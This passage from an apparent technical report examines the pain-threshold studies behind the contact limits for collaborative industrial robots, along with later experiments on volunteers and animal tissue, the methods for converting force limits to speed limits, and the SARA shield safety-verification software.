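| Chewing muscle | 9 N | 15 N | 26 N |
| Abdominal muscle | 14 N | 27 N | 47 N |
| Middle of the forehead | 17 N | 38 N | 66 N |
| Thigh muscle | 23 N | 52 N | 110 N |
| Pad of the index finger (non-dominant hand) | 35 N | 58 N | 102 N |

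A fingertip typically withstood about four times as much force as the chewing muscle before it hurt. The most sensitive tenth of the volunteers felt pain at the fingertip at 35 N or less, while the least sensitive tenth felt none until at least 102 N.

Most of this variation reflects real differences between people. A different examiner retested 20 volunteers about a week later, and their average force thresholds agreed closely with the first results (0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement). Women's thresholds were about a quarter lower than men's. Metal workers tended to have higher thresholds, especially at the hands and lower legs. Muttray and colleagues suspect that people who are very sensitive to pain avoid that kind of work. Age made little difference.

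Peak pressure was harder to measure consistently. The same comparison gave an agreement of 0.82 across all sites but only 0.19 at the thigh. Agreement can be low simply because the people in a small group resemble one another, so the thigh result may exaggerate the problem. Still, the thigh later received the highest pressure limit of any site outside the hand.

### The choice of the third quartile

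The onset of pain varied so much between people that the standards committee had to choose a point in the distribution as the limit. According to DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), an information sheet for manufacturers and inspectors, the pressure limits correspond to the third quartile of the Mainz results, the value that a quarter of the volunteers exceeded. Rounding the third quartiles to the nearest ten reproduces the limits for all 29 sites.

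So about three quarters of the volunteers would have been in pain at the limit. For the pad of the index finger on the non-dominant hand, the limit is 270 N/cm². The median volunteer felt pain there at 185 N/cm², and the most sensitive tenth at 84 N/cm² or less. If the committee had chosen the 10th percentile, the limit would be less than a third as high. Women's thresholds for peak pressure were lower than men's at nearly every site, so probably more than three quarters of women would feel pain at the limit.

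IFA's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015), a leaflet on the project, says only that "specific pressure values were selected from the data distribution" and doesn't explain why those values were chosen. One could defend a high percentile on the grounds that contact should be rare. DGUV tells designers to keep all contact to a minimum, and a limit for an occasional accident can reasonably be higher than one for contact that happens all day. But describing the result as the onset of pain is misleading, because for most of the volunteers pain began at lower pressures.

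The limits also differ between hands. The index finger pad has a limit of 300 N/cm² on the dominant hand and 270 N/cm² on the other. Muttray and colleagues found no clear difference between the sides and recommended using only the non-dominant values. The extra 30 N/cm² is probably chance variation in the sample, and there is no way to predict which hand a robot will touch.

### Force limits for blunt contact

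A padded robot arm spreads its force over a large area of skin, so the pressure may stay low even when the arm pushes hard enough to strain deeper tissue or knock someone over. The standard therefore limits force as well as pressure. According to DGUV, the force limits come from IFA's review of 180 literature sources and refer to injuries "below AIS 1", which presumably means harm too slight to rank on the scale.

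Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, attribute both the pressure limits and the force limits to the Mainz study, but the force limits don't match its measurements. In nine of the twelve body regions, the force limit is higher than every Mainz volunteer's average pain threshold. The limit for the face is 65 N, but the least sensitive volunteer felt pain in the chewing muscle at 50 N.

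That comparison makes the force limits look somewhat worse than they are, because the Mainz plunger was small and would hurt at a lower force than a broad, padded surface. But when the committee adopted the limits, nobody had measured pain thresholds for blunt contact across the whole body. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) calls the force limits preliminary for this reason. The paper's own measurements come from a later round of experiments.

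A robot must stay within both the force limit and the pressure limit, and the shape of the contact determines which it reaches first. Suppose a gripper traps the back of someone's non-dominant hand, where the limits are 140 N and 190 N/cm². If the pressure were even, the gripper would reach both limits at once at a contact area of 140 / 190 = 0.74 cm². With a larger area, it would reach the force limit first. If an edge touched only 0.25 cm² of skin, it would reach the pressure limit first, at about 48 N. DGUV reports that when a robot traps a hand or forearm, the pressure from the edges of tools and workpieces is usually the deciding factor. In such cases, making the gripper rounder or softer may help more than weakening the motor.

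Inspectors check compliance by fixing a measuring device in the robot's path. The device for testing hand limits contains a spring with a stiffness of 75 N per millimetre, similar to the 65 N per millimetre of the rod in the US test for car windows.

### Doubling the limits for brief contact

The plunger pressed slowly, so the Mainz results apply to quasi-static contact, a sustained push or squeeze. A collision usually starts with transient contact, a brief impact that the standard defines as lasting less than half a second. For most of the body, the standard allows twice the force and pressure during this phase.

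DGUV traces the factor of two to a 1997 Japanese study of pain tolerance and a paper by Mewes and Mauser on crushing points in machines. The factors in the literature were at least two and usually higher, so DGUV considered two cautious. The Wayne State curve for the head slopes gradually, but the robot standard has a single step, so a 10-millisecond impact and a 400-millisecond push have the same limit.

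The table compares sites with contrasting limits, all from DGUV. The last column doubles the sustained force where the standard permits it.

| Site | Pressure, sustained | Force, sustained | Force, brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the forehead | 130 N/cm² | 130 N | No value |
| Face (chewing muscle) | 110 N/cm² | 65 N | No value |
| Abdominal muscle | 140 N/cm² | 110 N | 220 N |
| Back of the hand (non-dominant) | 190 N/cm² | 140 N | 280 N |
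| Index finger pad (dominant) | 300 N/cm² | 140 N | 280 N |
| Kneecap | 220 N/cm² | 220 N | 440 N |

If a robot traps a hand, the first peak may therefore reach 280 N, but the force must then settle at 140 N or less. There is no multiplier for the head and face. DGUV wants designers to lay out the workplace so that the robot cannot touch the head, even if someone misuses the system in a foreseeable way. Where they cannot fully ensure this, they must minimize such contact and measure it. The robot must never touch the eyes or larynx.

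### Why the committee chose pain

IFA describes two possible criteria for a tolerable contact, the onset of pain and the onset of injury (swelling or a small bruise). According to Robotiq, a maker of robot grippers, early drafts of ISO/TS 15066 used the onset of injury, but the committee later switched to pain. This lowered the permitted forces, so robots have to move more slowly.

Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, give two reasons for the choice. The first is that nobody had accurate data on the threshold of mild injury, and collecting them would mean injuring volunteers on purpose. Existing cadaver and animal tests cannot provide the data, because they mostly involve loads severe enough to kill.

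The second reason is an assumption that pain comes before injury. If so, a limit that prevents pain also prevents injury. The Mainz results largely support this. The researchers recorded 12,047 measurements, including repeat tests on some volunteers, and found 173 cases of reddened skin, 12 slight abrasions and 16 small bruises, all of which healed completely. Muttray and colleagues concluded that pain thresholds are a safe limit for squeezing forces in healthy people.

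The bruises show that the assumption can fail. The 16 bruises occurred in ten people, mostly women, at the thigh, calf and pelvis. None appeared after the first press alone, so repeated loading of the same spot seems to matter. IFA counts even a small bruise as an injury, and ten of the 16 followed presses that all stayed within the force and pressure limits the committee later adopted. Ten minor bruises in 12,047 measurements are very few, but a worker whom a robot bumps in the same place every few minutes is exposed to similar repeated loading.

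The high percentile creates a larger gap in the argument. Each volunteer stopped the plunger when it began to hurt, so the study shows that people are rarely injured at their own pain thresholds. But a robot applies the same limit to everyone. At the thigh, the most sensitive tenth of the volunteers felt pain at 67 N/cm² or less, but the limit is 250 N/cm², nearly four times as high. Except when someone pressed the button late, the test never went much beyond these volunteers' thresholds, so the data cannot show whether contact at the limit would injure them.

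### What a pain limit commits the standard to

Behrens and colleagues explain that ISO/TS 15066 treats any unintended contact as a hazard and does not allow even a slight injury. The US crash limits, by contrast, allow some risk of serious injury.

The standard also has to rely on what people report. Only the volunteer knows when pressure has become pain, whereas a doctor can see a broken finger on an X-ray. IFA's *Pain threshold map* defines the pain threshold as something that a person perceives and the brain evaluates, and notes that it varies in the same person from one occasion to another. Muttray and colleagues warn readers not to be misled by the physical units, because the forces and pressures stand in for human sensations. Two people with the same reading may have quite different experiences.

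Pain is also a poor warning for some of the people the researchers excluded. Someone with nerve damage from diabetes may be injured before feeling anything, and someone who takes blood thinners may bruise from a contact that barely hurts. IFA's leaflet calls the volunteers representative, which is hard to accept because they were selected so carefully for good health. Muttray and colleagues caution that the results do not readily transfer to people who are ill. DGUV leaves this problem partly to the workplace, where the risk assessment should take the operator's health into account.

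### The 2025 standard

ISO published a revised version of ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots, in February 2025. The revision took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), and it incorporated the previously separate material on collaborative robots. Zanella and colleagues report that Annex M of the second part, ISO 10218-2:2025, kept the contact limits unchanged. The force limits that Behrens and colleagues had called preliminary are now part of a full international standard, even though newer measurements were available when it was published.

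The revision changed the meaning of "collaborative". Engineers and salespeople often use "collaborative robot", or "cobot", for a type of machine. Under the new standard, only an application can be collaborative, and an application includes the robot, its tool, workpiece, movements and surroundings. Zanella and colleagues explain that the old usage encouraged people to believe such robots were safe by design and to neglect other precautions.

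The contact limits support this change. A light, padded arm may stay well below the limit of 190 N/cm² when it brushes against a hand, but exceed it once it is fitted with a narrow metal gripper. A heavy workpiece adds moving mass, which increases the force of an impact. DGUV had already warned in 2017 that a robot described as "lightweight" is not necessarily safe, and that large, angular or heavy workpieces were unsuitable for this kind of collaboration. The company that assembles the application has to show that the application meets the limits, and check again after changing the tool or the program.

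The ISO (2025) standard applies only to industrial workplaces. It excludes medical robots, household products and service robots that the public can approach, and it does not cover the hazards that arise when the public or non-working adults have access to an industrial robot. This scope fits the evidence, since the Mainz researchers tested only adults of roughly working age. A company that installs an industrial arm in a shop or a kitchen would need limits for a much wider range of people.

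## Later experiments on the robot contact limits

The force limits for collaborative robots came from older literature, and the pressure limits came from a single pain study. Since 2016, teams in Germany and South Korea have measured pain thresholds on new groups of volunteers, and another German team has tested sharp objects on animal tissue. The volunteers felt pain below the standard's limits on most of the body, with the main exception being force on the hand.

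### The Fraunhofer tests of clamping and impact

Between 2015 and 2019, the Fraunhofer IFF, a research institute in Magdeburg, tested 112 volunteers for the German accident insurers. Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, report roughly 29,000 individual results from 28 of the standard's 29 body sites. They left out the neck muscle because a load there could make someone lose consciousness and fall.

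For clamping, the researchers used the same pressing device as the Mainz study. For impact, they swung a pendulum of about 6 or 16 kg into each volunteer at up to 1.25 metres per second (m/s), a little faster each time, until the volunteer reported slight pain. The threshold lies between the last two blows, so they took the midpoint. Volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones so they would not tense their muscles in advance.

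The team measured pressure with the 14 mm metal plunger from Mainz, and force with a foam disc 30 mm across, representing a blunt robot surface. The table compares the force limits with the third quartile of the Fraunhofer results, the percentile the standard uses for pressure.

| Site | Clamping, standard | Clamping, Fraunhofer | Impact, standard | Impact, Fraunhofer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal muscle | 110 N | 63 N | 220 N | 82 N |
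| Kneecap | 220 N | 175 N | 440 N | 309 N |
| Back of the hand (non-dominant) | 140 N | 143 N | 280 N | 253 N |
| Index finger pad (non-dominant) | 140 N | 159 N | 280 N | 411 N |

For clamping, the standard's force limit is above the Fraunhofer value at 18 of the 28 sites. The other ten are all on the hand or lower leg. The results also cast doubt on the rule that doubles the limits for brief contact. At the fingertip, people tolerated 2.6 times as much force in an impact as in clamping, but at the abdomen they tolerated only 1.3 times as much.

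In 2022 the Fraunhofer team published a statistical model that gives the force or pressure for any percentile and any mix of men and women:

$$\ln y_q = \beta_0 + \beta_1 g + \alpha \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Here $y_q$ is the load at which a proportion $q$ of people feel pain, and $g$ is the share of men in the group. For a blunt impact on the thigh, $\beta_0$ is 4.76, $\beta_1$ is 0.49 and $\alpha$ is 0.24. The third quartile is then 152 N for women and 248 N for men. A committee that wanted to protect all but the most sensitive tenth of women would have to choose 69 N, whereas the standard allows 440 N.

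### Doubts about the Mainz pressures

To check that their results were comparable, the Fraunhofer researchers repeated the Mainz test on a control group of 11 people. The forces at which pain began were similar to those in Mainz, but the pressures were much lower at most sites. Behrens and Pliske concluded that the Mainz pressures do not represent people's actual pain thresholds and recommended replacing them.

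Eleven people are a small sample, but two larger studies at Kyung Hee University in South Korea also found lower pressures. Park and colleagues tested 90 men at 15 sites with a probe the same size as the Mainz plunger. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds in Physical Contact* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2022) tested 40 men in their twenties at all 29 sites, using a small hard probe for pressure and a larger rubber one for force. It recorded the onset of pain and the most pain each man could bear.

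All the values below are third quartiles for clamping, in N/cm². The hand sites are on the non-dominant side.

| Site | Standard | Fraunhofer, 11 people | Korea, 90 men | Korea, 40 men: onset | Korea, 40 men: most bearable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 130 | 110 | 124 | 61 | 292 |
| Abdominal muscle | 140 | 40 | 91 | 39 | 167 |
| Index finger pad | 270 | 76 | 201 | 135 | 355 |
| Back of the hand | 190 | 175 | 234 | 148 | 668 |
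| Thigh muscle | 250 | 78 | 94 | 71 | 267 |

Among the 90 men, the third quartile was below the standard's limit at every site except the back of the hand. Among the 40 men, pain onset was below the pressure limit at all 29 sites. One would expect the Korean values to be high, because neither study included women, whose thresholds tend to be lower. Park and colleagues also had their volunteers stop the machine at a pain of 4 or 5 on a scale of 10, which is stronger than the barely noticeable pain used in Mainz.

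A likely source of the disagreement is how the teams measured peak pressure. The Fraunhofer team's 2022 paper gives the Mainz force threshold for the abdominal muscle as 36 N, which averages about 18 N/cm² over the face of the plunger. The limit of 140 N/cm² is about 7.6 times that average. In the Fraunhofer control group, tested with the same plunger on the same muscle, the third quartile of the peak pressure was only 2.3 times the average pressure at the corresponding force. Both teams had to estimate the pressure at the plunger's corners, so they may have processed similar readings differently.

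The pressure limits are therefore probably too high for soft parts of the body such as the abdomen and thigh. The right replacements are less clear, because the new studies' results for the fingertip differ by a factor of more than two.

### Limits based on bearable pain

Han and colleagues argue that a limit based on the most pain a person can bear would let robots work faster with little extra risk. They told the men in their study to stop when they could hardly endure the pain or felt that going on might injure them. A few had reddened skin or minor bruises afterwards, and a specialist judged that none needed treatment. One to two days later, the men reported that some sites still hurt when pressed, most often the base of the neck and the breastbone.

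This is reasonable evidence that one slow press at that level rarely injures a healthy man in his twenties, but it is a weak basis for a limit that would also apply to a 60-year-old woman or to someone the robot hits repeatedly. The volunteers could also stop the test at any time, while a worker with a trapped hand may not be able to stop the robot.

The same data show that the existing limits can allow severe pain. At the thigh, the standard sets its limit for the onset of pain at 250 N/cm², but three quarters of the men had reached the most pressure they could bear by 267 N/cm².

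### Free limbs and bruises

The Fraunhofer researchers strapped the body part in place during impacts, although in many real collisions an arm or leg can recoil. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, a joint Korean and German trial published in 2024, left the limb free. A pendulum of about 13 kg struck the upper arm and thigh of 37 men aged 19 to 32, at speeds from 0.8 to 2 m/s. The two metal impactors were a wedge with an edge radius of 5 mm and a cylinder with a radius of 40 mm.

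The third quartiles were higher than the Fraunhofer values but below the standard's limits. Free movement may explain the difference from Fraunhofer, but so may the all-male sample and the different impactor shapes. The wedge generally caused pain at a lower force than the cylinder, so a single force limit per body site cannot suit every robot surface. The researchers also tried to record pressure but discarded the data because the film did not cover the contact evenly and was probably too slow. Inspectors checking the pressure limits for brief contact may have the same difficulty.

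*From Head to Toe* (Behrens and Elkmann, 2019) reports two impacts from another Fraunhofer experiment. Both blows landed on the arm or hand at about 1 m/s with a mass of about 16.5 kg. The first produced 928 N and a peak pressure of 80 N/cm², and the volunteer rated the pain 3. The second produced only 292 N but 366 N/cm², and the rating was 4. Switching from a rule based on force alone to one based on pressure alone would change the first blow's ranking from far worse than the second to far milder.

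Those blows were part of a pilot study of injury itself, in groups of 14, 4 and 3 people. The researchers increased the speed until a bruise or swelling appeared, and waited more than a week between blows. Power density, the energy delivered per unit of area and time, was the only measure whose injury threshold did not seem to depend on the shape of the impactor. This result is worth following up, but the groups were too small to base a limit on it yet.

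Behrens and Elkmann also found that magnetic resonance imaging detects injuries that a visual check misses. This makes the pain studies less reassuring, because they mostly looked for injuries on the skin. One of the pair's slides lists the pain thresholds as higher than the injury thresholds, in which case a pain limit would not prevent injury. The team's 2022 paper contradicts the slide, citing early results in which bruising or swelling began at about three times the load that first caused pain. The slide may have the two thresholds reversed.

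### Sharp objects on pig feet

All the volunteer studies used rounded or padded surfaces. Under the standard, designers should avoid sharp edges, but they cannot always do so on a robot that drives screws or handles circuit boards. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich tested animal tissue to find limits for contact with sharp edges.

Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, describe 351 drop tests on pigs' dew claws, the small toes at the back of the foot, and 117 on chicken drumsticks. They dropped three aluminium shapes (a wedge, a pointed corner and a thin sheet) onto specimens resting on a table, to represent a clamped finger. The masses ranged from 0.5 to 8 kg and the speeds from 0.2 to 2 m/s. They then examined the skin and cut the specimens open, and found injuries ranging from imprints and cuts to damaged muscle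 and broken bone.

The researchers recorded mass and speed because engineers can calculate both for a robot in advance, whereas force and pressure have to be measured on the finished application. The relevant mass is the effective mass, which is what the arm presents at the point and in the direction of contact.

*Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (2024) describes a second series, in which the group used a pendulum and let the pig's foot recoil, as a free hand would. Both series covered only impacts perpendicular to the skin.

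### Glancing impacts and energy limits

A tool is more likely to scrape along a moving hand than to hit it squarely. Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, studied such glancing impacts in 1,080 tests with two pendulums. One carried a pig's toe or foot and had the effective mass of a forearm and hand (2.6 kg) or of a whole arm (6.4 kg). The other represented the robot and had an effective mass of about 1.4 to 9.5 kg. It struck at 1, 1.5 or 2 m/s and at an angle of 45 or 70 degrees (90 degrees would be perpendicular).

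The researchers sorted the results into five classes of severity:

- S0: no visible injury, or a mark that fades
- S1: a minor injury that needs first aid, such as a cut or graze
- S2: a reversible injury that needs professional treatment, such as a damaged tendon or broken bone
- S3: an irreversible injury, such as an amputation
- S4: a fatal injury

They expected no S3 or S4 injuries at these energies. With 540 tests at each angle, they counted:

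| Result | 45 degrees | 70 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Skin imprint | 154 | 255 |
| Skin cut | 27 | 80 |
| Skin abrasion | 31 | 19 |
| Tendon injury | 1 | 6 |
| Probability of injury (imprints excluded) | 11% | 19% |

The steeper angle caused more injuries overall, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But abrasions were more common at the shallower angle, where the tool slides further. Heavier arms were also injured more often, presumably because they recoil less.

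To set limits, Kirschner and colleagues calculated the robot's kinetic energy, $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, in each test. For each type of injury, they drew a box plot of the energies at which it had occurred and took the end of the lower whisker as the limit. The limits for cuts and abrasions were 0.78 joules (J) for the pointed corner, 1.10 J for the sheet and 2.68 J for the wedge.

A whisker is a poor substitute for an injury risk curve because it leaves out the tests that caused no injury and therefore cannot give the probability of injury at any energy. Its position also depends on which energies the laboratory tested. The lowest-energy test with the corner used about 0.72 J, just below the limit of 0.78 J. The researchers acknowledge that some cuts occurred even at the lowest settings, and they call for tests at lower energies.

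The limits for S2 injuries are even less certain. The method gave a limit of 3.78 J at 70 degrees, but the only tendon injury at 45 degrees, supposedly the safer angle, occurred at 2.87 J.

Energy alone is also a poor way to distinguish injured from uninjured specimens. At 70 degrees, the median energy was 4.71 J in tests without injury and 7.81 J in tests with S1 injuries, and the two ranges overlapped heavily. The researchers point out that injury depends on energy density, so each limit is valid only for contact areas similar to the one tested.

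Perpendicular impacts on a free hand broke the skin at less than half the energy of glancing ones, so the perpendicular limit for the corner should be below about 0.4 J. For comparison, a blunt object that reaches the standard's 280 N limit for brief contact with the hand puts about 0.52 J into the spring of the inspectors' measuring device. The two situations differ, but judging by these figures, a sharp corner could cut skin at an energy that the standard would allow from a blunt surface.

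### From pig skin to human hands

A pig's toe has bones and soft tissue arranged much like those of a finger. But its skin is 1 to 6 mm thick, compared with about 2.3 mm on the back of a human hand, and heat treatment at the slaughterhouse toughens it. The team therefore added chicken, which has skin 0.6 to 1.5 mm thick, though its hollow bones make it a poor model for fractures.

Limits based on skin tougher than a person's would be too lenient. Kirschner and colleagues assume that human thresholds are no higher than the pig's, so they may well be lower. The team checked its first data set by having a robot push a screwdriver and a circuit board into specimens against a wall, but those specimens were also pig toes. Dead tissue also cannot swell or feel pain, so these tests cannot show whether a contact that leaves the skin intact would meet the standard's criterion.

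Workplace injury records would provide evidence from living people. As evidence that hands and fingers are most at risk, Kirschner and colleagues cite German accident statistics and an analysis by Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) of severe robot injuries reported to the US workplace safety agency. Such records can help researchers decide what to test, but reports of severe injuries cannot validate a limit for pain because they leave out contacts that caused only pain. To check the limits the way they have checked car ratings, researchers would also need to know how many contacts injured nobody, and the force, contact area and body part involved in each contact.

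## Proving that a robot stays within contact limits

When a robot arm hits someone, its motors react too slowly to reduce the first peak of force. That peak depends on the arm's speed at impact and on the masses of the arm and the body part. Vorndamme, Melone and colleagues conclude in *Safe Robot Reflexes* that a robot can keep the first peak within the limits only by slowing down before contact. Engineers therefore convert each force limit into a limit on speed or energy, which a controller can check many times a second while the robot is still moving freely.

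### From a force limit to a speed limit

Zanella and colleagues reconstruct the conversion in ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 specification whose limits remain in the current standard. The conversion treats a collision as two masses joined by a spring. A robot with effective mass $m_R$ moves at speed $v$ into a body part with effective mass $m_H$, which is at rest. The spring, with stiffness $k$, represents the soft tissue between them.

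On contact, the spring slows the robot and pushes the body part away. It reaches its greatest compression when both masses move at the same speed, $v_*$. The total momentum stays the same, so

$$v_* = \frac{m_R}{m_R+m_H}\,v$$

The two masses now have less kinetic energy than the robot had before the collision, and the spring has stored the difference:

$$\frac{1}{2}m_R v^2 - \frac{1}{2}(m_R+m_H)v_*^2 = \frac{1}{2}m v^2, \qquad m = \frac{m_R m_H}{m_R+m_H}$$

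Here $m$ is the reduced mass, which is always smaller than either of the two masses. A spring that pushes back with force $F$ stores an energy of $F^2/2k$. Setting the two energies equal, with $F$ as the force limit, gives the highest permitted speed:

$$v_{max} = \frac{F}{\sqrt{k m}}$$

The force peaks when compression is greatest, so the peak is the same whether the robot and the body part then bounce apart or move on together.

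Suppose a robot with an effective mass of 10 kg bumps into a forearm. The forearm's limit for brief contact is 320 N. *Cobot Safety*, an online guide to the standard, lists the forearm's stiffness as 40 newtons per millimetre (N/mm), or 40,000 N/m. The standard sets its effective mass at 2 kg. An average man's forearm weighs about 1.4 kg, but part of the upper arm and shoulder recoils with it. The reduced mass is 10 × 2 / 12 = 1.67 kg, and the speed limit is 320 / √(40,000 × 1.67), or about 1.24 metres per second (m/s). At that speed the tissue stores 1.28 joules (J), which agrees with the standard's energy limit of 1.3 J for the forearm.

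If the forearm is resting against a table, it cannot recoil. It then acts like an infinitely heavy mass, so the reduced mass rises to the robot's full 10 kg and the speed limit drops to 0.51 m/s. The limit drops further if the designer also uses the lower force limit for sustained contact, 160 N:

| How the designer treats the contact | Force limit | Forearm | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, brief | 320 N | 2 kg | 1.24 m/s |
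| Sustained, but the forearm can recoil | 160 N | 2 kg | 0.62 m/s |
| Clamped, first peak only | 320 N | Immovable | 0.51 m/s |
| Clamped, sustained | 160 N | Immovable | 0.25 m/s |

According to Zanella and colleagues, ISO/TS 15066 handles clamping as in the second row, lowering the force limit but keeping the formula for a body part that can move away. They think this may underestimate the risk and recommend the method in the last row. For this robot, the specification's method permits almost two and a half times the speed that theirs does. The third row fits the inspectors' rule that the first peak may reach twice the sustained limit, but the robot must then also stop pressing.

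The specification treats legs as nearly immovable. A thigh weighs about 10 kg, but the specification gives it an effective mass of 75 kg because a standing person cannot pull a leg back from an impact.

Small contact areas also reduce the permitted speed. The back of a free hand has a stiffness of 75 N/mm and an effective mass of 0.6 kg. If the same robot hits it, the force limit for brief contact, 280 N, permits a speed of 1.36 m/s. If an edge touches only 0.25 cm² of skin, the robot reaches the pressure limit for brief contact at 95 N, which reduces the permitted speed to 0.46 m/s.

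### Errors in the mass and the stiffness

An arm's effective mass depends on how its joints are bent and on the direction of the contact. A person's arm behaves similarly: a sideways push on the hand easily swings the forearm, while a push along a straight arm meets the resistance of the whole body. The exact formula is

$$m_u = \left(u^T J M^{-1} J^T u\right)^{-1}$$

where $u$ is the direction of contact, the matrix $M$ describes how the arm's mass resists movement of its joints, and the matrix $J$ relates the speeds of the joints to the speed of the contact point. Both matrices change as the arm moves.

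ISO/TS 15066 offers a much simpler estimate of the robot's effective mass: half the total mass of its moving parts, plus the full payload. In *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020) tested this estimate by driving two collaborative robots, a UR10e and a KUKA LBR iiwa, down onto a force gauge as stiff as a hand. They measured more than 400 impacts per robot at various heights and distances from the base.

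The UR10e has about 30 kg of moving parts, so its estimated effective mass is 15 kg. With the hand immovable, the formula permits 0.26 m/s under the brief limit of 280 N. At 0.25 m/s it predicts a peak of 265 N everywhere. The equation that Svarny and colleagues fitted to their measurements gives very different forces at that speed:

| Position of the contact | Peak force |
|---|---|
| 52 cm from the base, 14 cm above it | about 465 N |
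| 89 cm from the base, 46 cm above it | about 175 N |

A company that relied on the formula would exceed the limit by two thirds near the base and run the robot more slowly than necessary farther out. The researchers suggest measuring the force instead, and they fitted their equation to measurements at only 27 combinations of position and speed. The equation is valid only for one robot with one set of safety settings, because the controller's reaction to a collision also affects the force.

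Zanella and colleagues calculated the effect for another robot, the Franka Emika Panda. The standard's estimate of 5.5 kg was usually too high, which made speed limits lower than necessary, at 56% to 90% of the average for the exact formula. In some positions, however, an arm's effective mass can exceed the estimate, and the speed limit is then too high. A proof of safety must use a value that the effective mass never exceeds, and half the moving mass does not meet that condition.

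The stiffness values are uncertain as well. Fraunhofer IFF, which measured newer pain thresholds, warns that new force limits would need new stiffness values, because tests of robots would otherwise give incorrect results and could endanger workers. If the forearm's true stiffness were 60 N/mm instead of 40, the safe speed in the first example would fall from 1.24 to 1.01 m/s.

### What a controller gains from knowing more

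A controller can allow higher speeds if it has better information. For the Panda and a free forearm, Zanella and colleagues calculate an average speed limit of 1.69 m/s using the exact effective mass and 1.32 m/s using the standard's mass estimate. The limit falls to 0.34 m/s if the controller must also account for possible clamping of the forearm. If the body part at risk is unknown, the controller must use the limit for the face, which is 0.10 m/s. Most factories have no system that tracks people reliably, so they have to use the lower limits.

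Engineers have also tried to prove properties of a robot that do not depend on where people are. One popular property is passivity, which roughly means that the robot cannot generate an unlimited amount of energy. Designers often ensure this with a virtual energy tank, which is a software tally of the energy the controller may still use. A passive robot remains stable in contact with any passive object, even one that nobody has modelled.

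Zanella and colleagues warn that researchers often confuse passivity with safety. If a designer fills the energy tank with a huge amount of energy at the start, the proof of passivity still holds, but the robot can release enough energy in a moment to hurt someone. To protect people, the designer has to base the starting amount on an injury or pain limit, which the proof does not provide.

### How SARA shield works

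Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, aim for a proof about the contact itself. Their software, SARA shield, checks the movements that another program proposes for the robot. That program may be learned, because the proof does not depend on how it chooses movements.

The software first calculates where the person and the robot could be in the next moments. A motion-tracking system measures the person's pose, and the software assumes that each body part may move at up to 1.6 m/s in any direction. Within a tenth of a second, a hand could be up to 16 cm from its last position. The software adds a margin for measurement error and delay, then encloses all the possible positions in a capsule (a cylinder with rounded ends), which is called the hand's reachable set. It calculates similar sets for the other body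 parts and for each link of the robot. The sets are deliberately too large, so that the real person and robot always stay inside them.

Before each small step, SARA shield plans the step and a complete braking manoeuvre along the same path, then checks both. The robot takes the step only if the whole sequence passes; otherwise, it carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed. Because the robot starts from a standstill and always has a verified stop, by induction it never has to make an unverified movement. In the laboratory, the controller ran about 167 times a second.

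If the reachable sets of a robot link and a body part do not overlap, they cannot touch, and the link can move at full speed. If the sets do overlap, the software checks whether the contact could clamp the body part against something fixed, such as a table. It can rule this out in any of three cases:

- the body part cannot reach the table
- the gap between the link and the table is wider than the body part
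- every point of the link is moving away from the relevant surfaces of the table

The software uses similar tests for clamping between two robot links. If it cannot rule out clamping, it treats the contact as clamped. It also adds the widths of body parts that might be touching, since two hands can get stuck in a gap that is too wide to trap one.

In the last step, the energy check, the software calculates the kinetic energy the robot could bring to the contact and compares it with a limit for the body part, the type of contact and the shape of the tool. If the energy exceeds the limit at any point where contact is possible, the sequence fails and the robot brakes.

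Using the robot's kinetic energy avoids the problem that effective mass depends on the angle of contact, which nobody knows in advance. It also makes the check stricter for blunt contact. A robot that behaved like a single 10 kg mass would have 1.3 J of kinetic energy at 0.51 m/s, so the software would limit it to that speed near a forearm, even if the forearm could recoil. The spring formula would permit 1.24 m/s.

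This step has a small mathematical gap. The software calculates the energy only at the beginning and end of each time interval, and the energy could be higher in between. The intervals are short, so the difference should be slight, but a complete proof would have to bound it.

### Tests of speed and contact energy

To test how much the protection slows a robot down, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks for three minutes each, such as stacking blocks and driving screws. They then simulated a robot arm moving between two points on the same tabletop under several safety methods. The table gives the average share of its path that the robot completed with a blunt tool, compared with the same robot without protection.

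| Method | Progress | Proved safe under the paper's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | 6.8% | Yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | No |
| Stop at the last moment before a possible contact | 59.2% | Yes |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s when anyone is within 0.73 m | 64.5% | No |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamped | 82.3% | Yes |
| Limit speed by effective mass, assuming a motionless person | 83.4% | No |
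| SARA shield | 92.6% | Yes |

The standard treats 0.25 m/s as safe for any contact, but Thumm and colleagues point out that at that speed a heavy robot can exceed the force limits and a sharp tool can cause injuries. The two methods that use this speed were therefore slower and less safe than SARA shield.

SARA shield did better than stopping before contact because it allows gentle contact. Distinguishing free from clamped contact improved the result from 82.3% to 92.6%, which is harder to explain. The published energy limits for a blunt tool are the same for both types of contact, so the distinction should have made no difference with that tool. The gain was almost identical with sharp tools, where the limits do differ.

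The robot stood still during the recordings, so people had no reason to avoid it. In a further test they worked beside the moving robot, with similar results of 93.7% for SARA shield and 55.9% for stopping before contact.

The researchers also measured impacts. For clamped contact, the robot struck a force gauge five times for each combination of four tool shapes and five body parts, and no reading exceeded its limit. The researchers entered the position of the imaginary body part by hand, so these tests checked the robot's energy control but not the tracking of people.

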